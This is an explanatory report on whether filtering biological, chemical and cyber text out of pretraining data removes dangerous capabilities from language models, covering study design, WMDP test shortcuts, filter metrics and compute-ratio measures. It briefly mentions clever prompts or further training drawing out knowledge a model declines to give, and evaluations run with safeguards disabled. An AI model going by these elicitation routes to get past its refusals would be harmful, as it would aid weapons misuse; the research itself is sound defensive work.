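# How changes to training data affect the dangerous capabilities of AI models

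## What the question is and why it is hard to answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text, much of it taken from the internet. The developer decides what goes into the collection, which includes virology papers and descriptions of software flaws as well as recipes and football reports. If a developer worries that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, leaving out the relevant text seems like a simple solution. The question is whether a model trained on the remaining text would lack the dangerous ability or still learn it from that text.

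Informed people differ on how well filtering training data prevents dangerous capabilities. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, helped train a model without text related to biological threats. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, he commented that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That claim goes further than the experiment supports, since the model's test scores rose somewhat when the team later gave it the missing papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a less encouraging precedent. GPT-2, which Radford and others trained on English documents in 2019, still acquired basic French, apparently from stray French sentences inside English pages.

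The stakes have risen as models have become more capable. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, counting only those it did not refuse, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. In cybersecurity, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards disabled.

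### How a model learns from text

Training software first cuts text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it)

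A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that always gives it a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

This procedure treats dangerous and harmless text the same way. Predicting the next word of a virology paper takes some knowledge of virology, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters towards that knowledge just as it would towards the knowledge needed to predict a recipe. But each token adds its own term to the sum, so a developer can also remove the terms for a single phrase and keep those for the rest of the page.

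Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, takes the most computing power. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries. Many developers follow it with annealing, also called midtraining, a shorter stage on selected high-quality text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind Casper's remark, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then annealed them on another 50 billion that included extra instructional and specialist material.

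Post-training comes last and shapes behaviour and skills. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to programming problems. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used. This can limit how well developers control abilities through pretraining text, because a model that practises coding under automatic scoring can gain skills that no pretraining document spelled out.

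### Capabilities and propensities

A capability is what a model can do and how well it can do it under given conditions. It counts as dangerous if its misuse could cause large-scale harm. Developers define this more concretely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cybersecurity level for a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them unaided, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

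Both companies define danger by what someone using the model, or the model itself, could do, but experiments on training data usually measure something narrower. A common measure is WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for biological, chemical and cyber danger. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions and acknowledged that real biological misuse may also require abilities the test leaves out, such as using tools over many steps. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks certain facts, but weaker evidence about what a determined person could do with its help.

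A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as writing toxic text or agreeing to harmful requests. Most safety training targets propensities, so a model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to. Rathi and Radford argue that a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring out the explanation. Removing the relevant text from the training data is an attempt to remove the capability itself.

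Propensities and capabilities also seem to respond differently to changes in data. Other teams that filtered out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this happens with propensities because a model can show them without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts appear in a small share of its training documents and can therefore be withheld. This explanation fits virology well, but it is less clear whether it fits hacking. Breaking into a computer takes knowledge of specific flaws, but it also takes programming and planning, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

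### What a developer can change

A data intervention is any deliberate change to the material a model learns from. There are six main kinds:

- Document filtering drops every document that a word list or a classifier (a small model that sorts text) flags.
- Token filtering keeps the document but cancels the flagged tokens, either by leaving them out of the loss or by also putting a blank marker in their place.
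- Reweighting changes how often the model meets each kind of text, as developers already do when they favour good material during annealing.
- Adding text can mean mixing in deliberately false biology, which O'Brien and colleagues tried and found no better than filtering alone.
- Marking attaches a label to flagged passages, so that the model learns them as a separate kind of writing.
- Isolation, for example by a method called gradient routing, steers what the model learns from flagged text into one part of the network, which the developer can later switch off.

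An intervention has to be practical to run on trillions of tokens. The collection that O'Brien's team filtered held more than 400 million documents, and one person spending a minute on each would need over 3,000 working years to read them. The team instead searched every document for roughly 6,000 terms, which cleared about nine in ten, and used a classifier to check the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips. That percentage should be smaller for a bigger model trained on the same text, because the classifier does not have to grow with the model.

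It also has to work with imperfect labels, because every filter misses some dangerous text. The text that gets through is called leakage. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a thousand is dangerous in a collection of 10 trillion. That makes 10 billion dangerous tokens, and a filter that catches 99% of them lets 100 million through. For comparison, when O'Brien's team deliberately tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, they used about 150 million tokens of scientific papers, twice. Text scattered through trillions of other tokens may well teach a model less than the same text in concentrated form, but a filter that catches nearly everything can still leave a large amount of dangerous text in the data.

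The last requirement is that the model stays useful. In these experiments, the forget domain is the subject the model should be bad at, and the retain domain is everything it should stay good at. The two usually overlap, since a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker need some of the same papers. Rathi and Radford built this difficulty into their experiment by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. Crude filters may do less damage than expected. The word list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, yet EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by the research group that led the study, concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The team's paper is more cautious, warning that losing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

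### Three things to find out

Even if a filter worked perfectly, it would still be unclear what a model could learn from innocuous data, meaning text that a reasonable reviewer would pass as harmless. GPT-2's French does not answer this question, because it came from leakage, in the form of small pieces of French in the training text. Out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts from separate training documents into a conclusion that none of them states, is a harder case. Transfer, where training on one subject improves performance on another, is harder still. According to *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, The Decoder's news report on AISI's findings, the institute regards growing skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could delete every hacking tutorial and still produce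 a model that is good at hacking, unless the developer was also willing to make the model worse at programming.

It is also unclear how much material a model needs to learn a dangerous subject, and how good that material must be. A model might need thousands of expert papers, or a few good summaries might be enough. The answer determines how much dangerous material a developer can tolerate leaking into the training data. It also determines how hard it would be for someone else to put the knowledge back, which is a pressing concern for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. Good material is expensive to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents, which are harmless by design, and expect hazardous collections to be harder to build. They add that nobody understands well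 how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data could become more or less effective as models grow. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so material that slips past a filter might teach a large model something even if it teaches a small one nothing. Yet when Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. This result is encouraging but not decisive, because they filtered out medical knowledge and their largest model was tiny by current standards. O'Brien's team trained models of only one size and left the effect of scale to future work.

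### Why a finished model does not show the answer

The question is hard to answer mainly because a trained model contains no record of where its skills came from. Each training document slightly changes the same parameters, and no one can tell from the final parameters which documents made the difference. Statistical methods can estimate how much a given piece of training text influenced a given output. Rathi and Radford cite work in which the estimated influence varied sharply from one token to the next within a single document. These estimates help researchers decide where to look, but they don't establish what the model could have done without the text, particularly if many other documents contain the same information.

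The direct test is to retrain the model without the text and compare the two versions. This is rarely an option for a frontier model because, according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. One retraining would also test only one filter on one subject at one model size. Researchers instead train pairs of much smaller models that differ only in their training data, which is filtered for one model and left unfiltered for the other as a baseline.

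Small models make the question harder to answer, because a model must have an ability before anyone can measure its removal. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical exam questions, even when trained on unfiltered data, for a meaningful comparison. They had chosen medicine as a proxy because they could not afford models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. EleutherAI points out that harmless proxies also let researchers be fairly open about their data and results, whereas work on real dangerous capabilities would call for secrecy.

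Lack of money and commercial secrecy have also slowed research. Academic and non-profit groups have seldom had the money to pretrain models, and EleutherAI observes that the companies that do have it avoid revealing details for fear of competitors and copyright lawsuits. Their public statements tend to resemble the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which mentions filtering pretraining data for harmful content but gives no figures for how much text was removed or how this reduced the model's capabilities.

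## How a training experiment isolates the effect of data

The two models in a pair have the same architecture, number of parameters and training schedule, and differ only in whether they were trained on the forget-domain text. If the filtered model does worse than the unfiltered baseline on the forget domain and equally well on everything else, the missing text is the most likely reason. Most of the work is in ruling out other reasons and finding a test that measures what the experimenter cares about.

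### Building the pair

The experimenter first has to decide what the forget domain includes. "Dangerous biology" is too vague for a filter to apply, so O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that the WMDP team had collected, including those its biology questions were based on. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses four separate forget domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stands in for a company's private code. Each has about 40 million tokens, alongside 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general research papers.

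In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, which are strings of amino acids, much as language models are trained on text. A public database lists the organism each sequence comes from, so the team could remove viral proteins with far less guesswork than it takes to remove virology from web pages.

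The filter's boundary matters because comparing the two models shows only the effect of removing what the filter caught, which may be less than the whole subject. If the filtered model still answers some virology questions, it may have learned the answers from material the filter missed or worked them out from harmless data. The comparison alone can't show which, so an experimenter has to search the remaining data or try stricter filters. Maiwald's team tried stricter filters, the widest of which also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

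Next the experimenter builds the two collections, trains a model on each, and tests both models on material that neither was trained on. If near-copies of the test material remain in the training data, the baseline can score well by memorization, and its lead over the filtered model will look like a difference in ability. Maiwald's team therefore removed sequences related to the test proteins from the training data, and dropped any remaining near-duplicates from the tests.

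A single pair of models can isolate the effect of only one change to the training data. Testing how two kinds of text interact, for example whether hacking manuals have a larger effect on a model that already programs well, requires more than two models.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

If an experimenter deletes 8% of a training dataset and trains a model once through the rest, the filtered model gets 8% less training overall, including in general skills such as grammar, arithmetic and reading exam questions. It will probably score lower on virology, but deleting the same amount of unrelated text, such as football reports, would have caused part of that drop.

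To isolate the effect of removing text, researchers train both models on the same number of tokens. O'Brien's team trained every model on 550 billion tokens, and Maiwald's team used 150,000 training steps, or about 315 billion tokens, for every dataset. But something has to replace the removed text, and the choice of replacement can affect the result.

One option is to repeat some of the remaining text. If the removed documents were of average length, O'Brien's filtered models were trained a second time on about 9% of the pretraining text to reach the target, which is unlikely to do much harm. Heavy repetition can do more. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that for a model of 80 million parameters, loss on ordinary web text rose from 4.86 with no repetition to 5.27 when the training data was repeated 32 times. It rose from 4.53 to 6.04 for a mixture-of-experts model, which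 uses only part of its network for each token. An experimenter who removed most of a small specialist collection and repeated the rest could easily mistake this damage for the effect of the missing subject.

Researchers can also replace the removed data with fresh text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) started from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered collections held the same number of examples. Fresh text avoids repeating text but can change the mixture. If general web pages replace virology papers, the filtered model trains on less scientific writing of any kind, which may partly explain any poor performance on virology questions.

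O'Brien's team dealt with this in the annealing stage, where about 30% of the text was academic or encyclopaedic. For their weaker filter, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific material roughly steady. However, the replacements are closely related to the filtered subject, so the model may learn some of it from them. That would make the filter look less effective than it is, which is a safer error than overstating its effect.

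### Allowing for luck

Two training runs on the same data produce different models. A random seed, a number that starts the computer's random choices, sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text. Filtering also changes that order, because removing one document moves the later ones into different batches. Some of the difference between a filtered model and its baseline is therefore due to chance.

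*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), explains that if you run two training recipes once each and conclude that the second is worse, you are assuming that the first would score the same if you ran it again. When the study repeated one recipe with different random seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions. It adds that published error bars often cover only the uncertainty from the questions.

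In pretraining, how much results vary between runs depends on the measure. Loss on ordinary text is very stable. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation between runs of about 0.008 for a model of 300 million parameters. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found similar stability over five seeds on most kinds of text, but a standard deviation of up to 0.17 for loss on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on standard tests can vary even more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), scores varied greatly over eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, and substantial variation remained when every model was trained on the same data in the same order.

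*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports more reassuring results for three versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their scores differed by up to 1.7 percentage points on single tests, but their averages over ten tests differed by only 0.2 points. However, the three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so the comparison probably understates how much separately trained models would differ. A two-point drop on one test from one pair of models is weak evidence on its own, but the same drop in an average over many tests would be much more convincing.

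The obvious solution is to repeat each run with several seeds, but this is expensive. Each of O'Brien's models took about five days to train on 128 specialised chips, and the team had a $476,000 computing contract for all its pretraining. They released one model for each filter setting. Their main result is still hard to attribute to chance, because each of the four filter settings they compared produced a model that scored at least six points below the baseline on the same test.

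Roland's team ran three seeds for models of up to 800 million parameters but only one for those of 2 billion and 5 billion. This pattern is common, and it is a problem because the largest models are the most relevant to the frontier but have the weakest statistical support. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score moves between the last few saved versions of a single run, which takes less compute than running more seeds. This gives some idea of the noise, but it cannot directly show what a different starting point would have produced.

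### Checking the neighbours

If a filter makes a model worse at all of science, the experiment has not isolated the filter's effect on the dangerous capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question whether filtering one domain has large unintended effects on another. Tests of law or history are unlikely to reveal such damage, so the experimenter has to test the model on harmless subjects close to the filtered domain.

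O'Brien's team used the school and college biology questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They left out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with what they were trying to remove. Chen's team used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions and found that an overly aggressive filter hurt performance mainly in these subjects, which an average over all subjects could have hidden.

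The neighbouring subject also helps to rule out unfamiliarity with research papers as the reason a filtered model does badly on virology papers. Research papers have their own layout, citations and phrasing, and a model that has rarely been trained on them will predict them badly whatever the topic. Roland's team kept general research papers in every model's training data and prepared them in the same way as the forget-domain papers, so a filtered model that does badly on virology papers more likely lacks knowledge of virology.

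Many studies pass quickly over the statistical question of how to show that neighbouring capabilities are unharmed. Failing to find a significant drop does not show that there was none, because a noisy test can miss a real drop. Chen's team report no significant drop on any of their harmless tests, but their mathematics results were noisy. Maiwald and colleagues used a stricter method, called an equivalence test, to check whether they could rule out a change in loss larger than 0.02 on 3,000 non-viral proteins. They could do so comfortably, since the measured changes were no larger than 0.008.

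### WMDP and its shortcuts

The experimenter then tests what the two models know. For dangerous subjects, the most common test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The version described in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and the rest on cybersecurity.

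Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by working out the stages of a possible attack and what an attacker would need to know at each one. They could not publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they wrote instead about the earlier research it builds on, neighbouring topics, or single components of a larger weapon. One biology question, for example, is about which modified viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapists also need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

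The WMDP test has a serious flaw, because a model can answer many of its questions without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, where random guessing would score 25%. They then gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. One of the models had a knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so its training data probably didn't include the test.

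If models can answer test questions using shortcuts, the test could mislead an experimenter about how well a filter works. A model trained on filtered data might still score fairly well by using shortcuts, which would make the filter look less effective than it is. Or the filter might remove the exam-like documents from which models learn these shortcuts, and so appear more effective than it is.

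The team made two repaired versions. For the first, they discarded the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly from the options, which left 868. Some of these can still be guessed, since a question stayed in if even one model failed on it. But the published figures imply that the three models averaged about 30% on the 868, not far above chance.

In the second version, the team did not show the model the options. The software gives the model only the question, measures its cross-entropy loss on each of the four answers as a continuation, and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The loss is averaged per token, so short answers gain no advantage from their length. This format, known as cloze, does not work for questions with options such as "both A and C", so the team excluded 197 such questions and kept 1,076.

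The versions differ greatly. The table gives accuracy for O'Brien's unfiltered baseline and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger open-weight model of similar size that the team tested for comparison.

| Version of the biology test | Questions | Unfiltered baseline | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,273 | 52.8% | 72.4% |
| Guessable from the options | 405 | 73.3% | 89.1% |
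| Not guessed by all three models | 868 | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| Cloze, options not shown | 1,076 | 36.3% | 46.3% |

The choice of test version can change the conclusion. With the strong filter, O'Brien's model kept more than half of the baseline's lead over chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but none of it on the cloze version. The filtered model may have retained enough general biology to rule out some wrong options when it could compare them. If so, the multiple-choice score overstates what the model could produce unaided, but the cloze score may understate how useful it would be to someone who already has a list of possible answers.

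### Written answers and loss on text

Asking for a written answer removes the multiple-choice options and is closer to how people use a model. Rathi and Radford put common health questions to their filtered and unfiltered models, and had a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade each reply separately for relevance, coherence and correctness. Separate grades help because a filtered model can fail by writing fluent falsehoods or gibberish, and only the first looks like a loss of medical knowledge alone. As a control, the team gave the models everyday requests with similar wording but no medical content. The drawbacks of written answers are that the grader makes mistakes and the models need extra training before they can hold a conversation.

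The easiest measure to compute is cross-entropy loss on text from the forget domain. Rathi and Radford used medical papers for the forget domain, biology papers for the closest harmless subject, and papers on physics, philosophy and similar subjects for everything else. Loss can be measured without questions or a grader, changes smoothly, and works for models far too small to answer exam questions.

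Loss is harder to interpret, however. Most words in a virology paper are not about virology, and any competent model can predict many of them. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a few sample sentences and found that removing virology raised the loss on terms such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed it on words like "the" and "of". The average loss over a whole document combines both kinds of word. Loss can also make some interventions look more effective than they are. Rathi and Radford point out that cancelling the loss on medical tokens during training acts directly on the quantity the test later measures, so they also tested their largest models with exam questions and written answers.

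Loss varies less from run to run than exam scores do, but it is harder to interpret. Results are most convincing when both measures support the same conclusion.

### Putting accuracy on a common scale

A raw accuracy score on a four-option test is misleading because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. Chen's team correct for this with a relative score:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

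A score of 1 means that filtering made no difference, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. In the main result, the baseline model answered 33.7% of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, where guessing would get 25%. The score is therefore (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, so filtering removed 33% of the baseline's lead over chance.

The same result is also a fall in accuracy of 2.9 percentage points, or 9% of the unfiltered model's accuracy. All three figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Neither knew much, so the one-third reduction amounts to only about 4% of the answers.

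Dividing by a small lead also magnifies errors. Chen's team report an error of plus or minus 0.4 points for each accuracy. If the two errors are in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. With a baseline of 26%, a one-point drop by chance would appear as a 100% reduction. The formula also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge scores 25%, but shortcuts can raise that score.

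Prose and code have no chance level, so Chen's team use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Their score is 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so if filtering raises perplexity by 5%, the score is 0.95.

### Turning loss into compute

Differences in loss are also hard to interpret directly. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later, so a gap of 0.1 may represent an hour of training in one case and a month in another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert a filtered model's loss into a compute ratio, which is the share of the baseline's training compute at which the baseline reached the same loss.

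They record the baseline's loss on the domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is a power law:

L(s) = A × s^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A and α are constants that the fit determines. (Roland's team add another constant to s, which improves the fit early in training.) Turning the formula around gives the step at which the baseline had any given loss ℓ:

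s = (A / ℓ)^(1/α)

In an invented example, A = 10 and α = 0.1. After 100,000 steps, the baseline's loss on virology text is 10 × 100,000^(−0.1), or about 3.16. The filtered model finishes training with a loss of 3.98 on the same text. The baseline reached that loss after (10 / 3.98)^10, or about 10,000 steps, a tenth of the way through its training. The compute ratio is therefore 10,000 / 100,000 = 0.1, and the compute slowdown is its inverse, 10.

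The result depends heavily on how flat the curve is. With α = 0.05 instead of 0.1, the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.01 and a slowdown of 100. A modest gap in loss can therefore produce a very large slowdown, and a slowdown of 100 does not mean that the model has a hundred times less knowledge.

A ratio of zero is also unlikely. In one of Roland's experiments, which used children's stories, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 on a story topic missing from its training data. Much of predicting a story about a deadline depends on ordinary English, which the model had learned from the other stories.

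Rathi and Radford calculate slowdowns by comparing the final losses of baselines of different sizes, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size, rather than by following one baseline through its training. They measure how much less compute a fully trained unfiltered model could use and still match the filtered one. The two methods can give different results for the same pair of models, so their figures should not be compared directly.

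Extreme values also require extrapolating the curve beyond the measurements. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest model, but their models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and that range covers only about a 900-fold difference in compute.

### When a low score does not mean ignorance

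A model may have capabilities that a test doesn't reveal. Researchers call drawing out these capabilities elicitation, and its effect can be larger than that of any filter. Training on 122,000 practice questions raised the accuracy of Rathi and Radford's largest models from 23% to 66% on similar, unseen questions. Presumably most of this gain came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since a single pass through the practice set could not have taught the models that much about the world.

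This can distort the comparison if filtering affects exam technique. A word list that drops documents with virology terms will also drop some biology exams, and the filtered model may then do badly because it has had less practice with the format. O'Brien's team checked by training a baseline and a filtered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap of nearly ten points between them stayed almost the same. Lack of practice is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

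Roland's team also trained each filtered model briefly on the forget domain, using 512 passages (about half a million tokens), and recorded its best loss. If a model still had the knowledge in a suppressed form, this training should have restored it quickly. But the training also teaches the model, even though half a million tokens is few compared with the 40 million the filter withheld, and there is no sharp line between recovering suppressed knowledge and learning it for the first time.

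A small model may know too little about a dangerous subject for an experiment to show whether filtering reduces that knowledge. Random guessing on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions gives a score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts, so if a small baseline model scores 27%, even a perfect filter will seem to have no effect. O'Brien's team therefore trained their baseline until it passed 50% on the full biology test, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered models. Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web pages, so they switched to a collection of educational web pages.

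Strong models have begun to score near the top of the scale. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions. A test this easy for them can still reveal a large loss of knowledge, but it provides little evidence about which of them would be more useful to an expert.

### The distance from a proxy to real harm

Even a perfect measurement of these proxies would leave much unknown about dangerous capabilities, partly because the subject matter differs. Medicine, Lisp and the proteins of well-known viruses are stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Results carry over only if dangerous knowledge is spread through the training data in a similar way and overlaps with harmless knowledge to a similar degree. Nobody has publicly shown this for the most dangerous material.

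WMDP tests knowledge closer to the dangerous capabilities themselves, but it deliberately leaves out the most hazardous information. Li and colleagues reason that a model without the surrounding knowledge will also lack this information, and they report that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use. The inference is plausible for biology, where advanced techniques build on earlier ones, but it is weaker when the same material shapes both the filter and the test. O'Brien's team built their filter's word list from the WMDP papers, some of which had also supplied the test questions. The filter may therefore remove facts on the test more thoroughly than equally dangerous facts that the test omits.

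Li and colleagues add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to build a weapon. They consider a low score more informative, but this seems doubtful for hacking, because multiple-choice questions mostly don't test whether a model can find a flaw by reading a program carefully.

Finally, harm depends on the person using a model as well as on the model itself. Someone with laboratory training and a search engine may gain little from a model that scores 80%, while a beginner might gain a lot from one that scores 50% and explains things clearly. Researchers could measure this by giving filtered and unfiltered models to comparable groups of people and seeing how far each group gets with a realistic but harmless task. None of these five teams did so, and most of their models were too weak to make it worthwhile.

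## How dangerous text is found in a training set

A filter scores every document by how likely it is to belong to the forget domain, and removes those above a threshold. Two measures of its performance are precision, the share of removed documents that are dangerous, and recall, the share of dangerous documents that it removes.

Suppose that 100 documents in a collection of 10,000 are dangerous. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter flags 120 documents, 80 of them dangerous. Its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.05, the filter flags 500 documents, 98 of them dangerous. Precision falls to 20% and recall rises to 98%. Removing the flagged documents now discards 402 harmless ones instead of 40, but leaves only 2 dangerous ones in the training set instead of 20.

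Researchers often combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The higher threshold has an F1 of 0.73 and the lower one 0.33, even though the higher one lets through ten times as many dangerous documents. F1 is therefore a poor metric for a developer who wants to keep dangerous documents out and has enough data to discard some harmless ones.

Precision also depends on how common dangerous text is. At the lower threshold, this filter flags 98% of dangerous documents and about 4% of harmless ones. On a test set where half the documents were dangerous, its precision would be 96% instead of 20%. Dangerous text usually makes up a far larger share of test sets than of the web, so filters tend to look more precise in tests than they are in use.

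### A word list and a classifier

The *Deep Ignorance* filter starts with a word list. To make it, O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the 24,453 WMDP papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and asked it to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The team then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "newcastle disease virus" but also broader ones such as "bioinformatics".

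Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the training data without further checks. The strong filter removes the rest, which made up 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents.

The word list had a recall of 98% on a test set of research papers and rewritten versions of them. This figure is probably too high, because the instructions for turning papers into lectures required keeping all the technical terms, which makes the lectures easy for a word list to catch. The team did not measure recall on the actual training data because that would have meant labelling a very large number of documents. It is therefore unknown how often the list misses a forum thread or a page in another language.

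Precision was 58% on the same test set and appears to be much lower on web pages. Llama labelled only about 11% of roughly 75,000 web documents flagged by the list as containing the target knowledge. If that sample is typical, almost nine in ten of the web pages that the strong filter removes are harmless.

The second stage is meant to keep some of the documents that the first stage flagged. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were research papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have learned to recognise the style of a paper instead of its subject. To prevent this, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and also added web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier reads long documents in chunks and removes the whole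 document if any chunk scores high.

The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so the classifier had to be almost certain that a document was harmless before it stayed in. With this setting, the filter removed 4.96% of annealing documents, about half as many as the word list alone. With a threshold of 0.5 it removed 2.02% of annealing documents and 0.94% of pretraining documents. (The team's "weak filter" uses the classifier only for annealing and the word list alone for pretraining.)

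Even together, the two stages removed some surprising documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. The team deliberately erred towards removing too much, and expects that better filters could remove far less for the same effect.

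The pipeline used little compute, and about half of it went to generating synthetic training examples for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for the next model.

### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that a more capable classifier did not make a better filter. In the most expensive method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's strongest models, judged each document against a written definition of harmful content. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did the same job for less. The cheapest methods searched for telltale pairs of words or for names on a list.

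Another method, called holdout loss, compares the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a model specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. They made the harmless documents by asking Claude exam questions in chemistry and biology, and the harmful ones by putting WMDP questions to a version of Claude that does not refuse. The prompted Claude classifier did best on this test, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

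Running Claude over an entire pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the team scanned the collection with the small classifier and, in one variant, added Claude as a second step. They then trained language models on the filtered data. The small classifier alone lowered the models' WMDP scores. The second step had the best test score of all, but adding it wiped out this benefit. The models' WMDP scores were then slightly higher than with no filtering, though that small rise may well be chance.

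The likely cause is distribution shift, meaning that the test documents differed from the ones the filter had to sort. A language model wrote the test documents as answers to exam questions, and each was either clearly about weapons or clearly not. Real pages are messier, and a hazardous detail may take up one paragraph of an otherwise ordinary article. The team also suspects that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The order of the steps may have made matters worse. If Claude reviewed only what the small model had flagged, it could not catch anything the small model had missed, and any dangerous document Claude wrongly cleared would have returned to the training data.

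Test scores can still be useful if the test resembles the real task. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on pages from the same web collection they were going to filter. When they set each classifier to flag 20% of all tokens, the ones with higher test scores made better filters.

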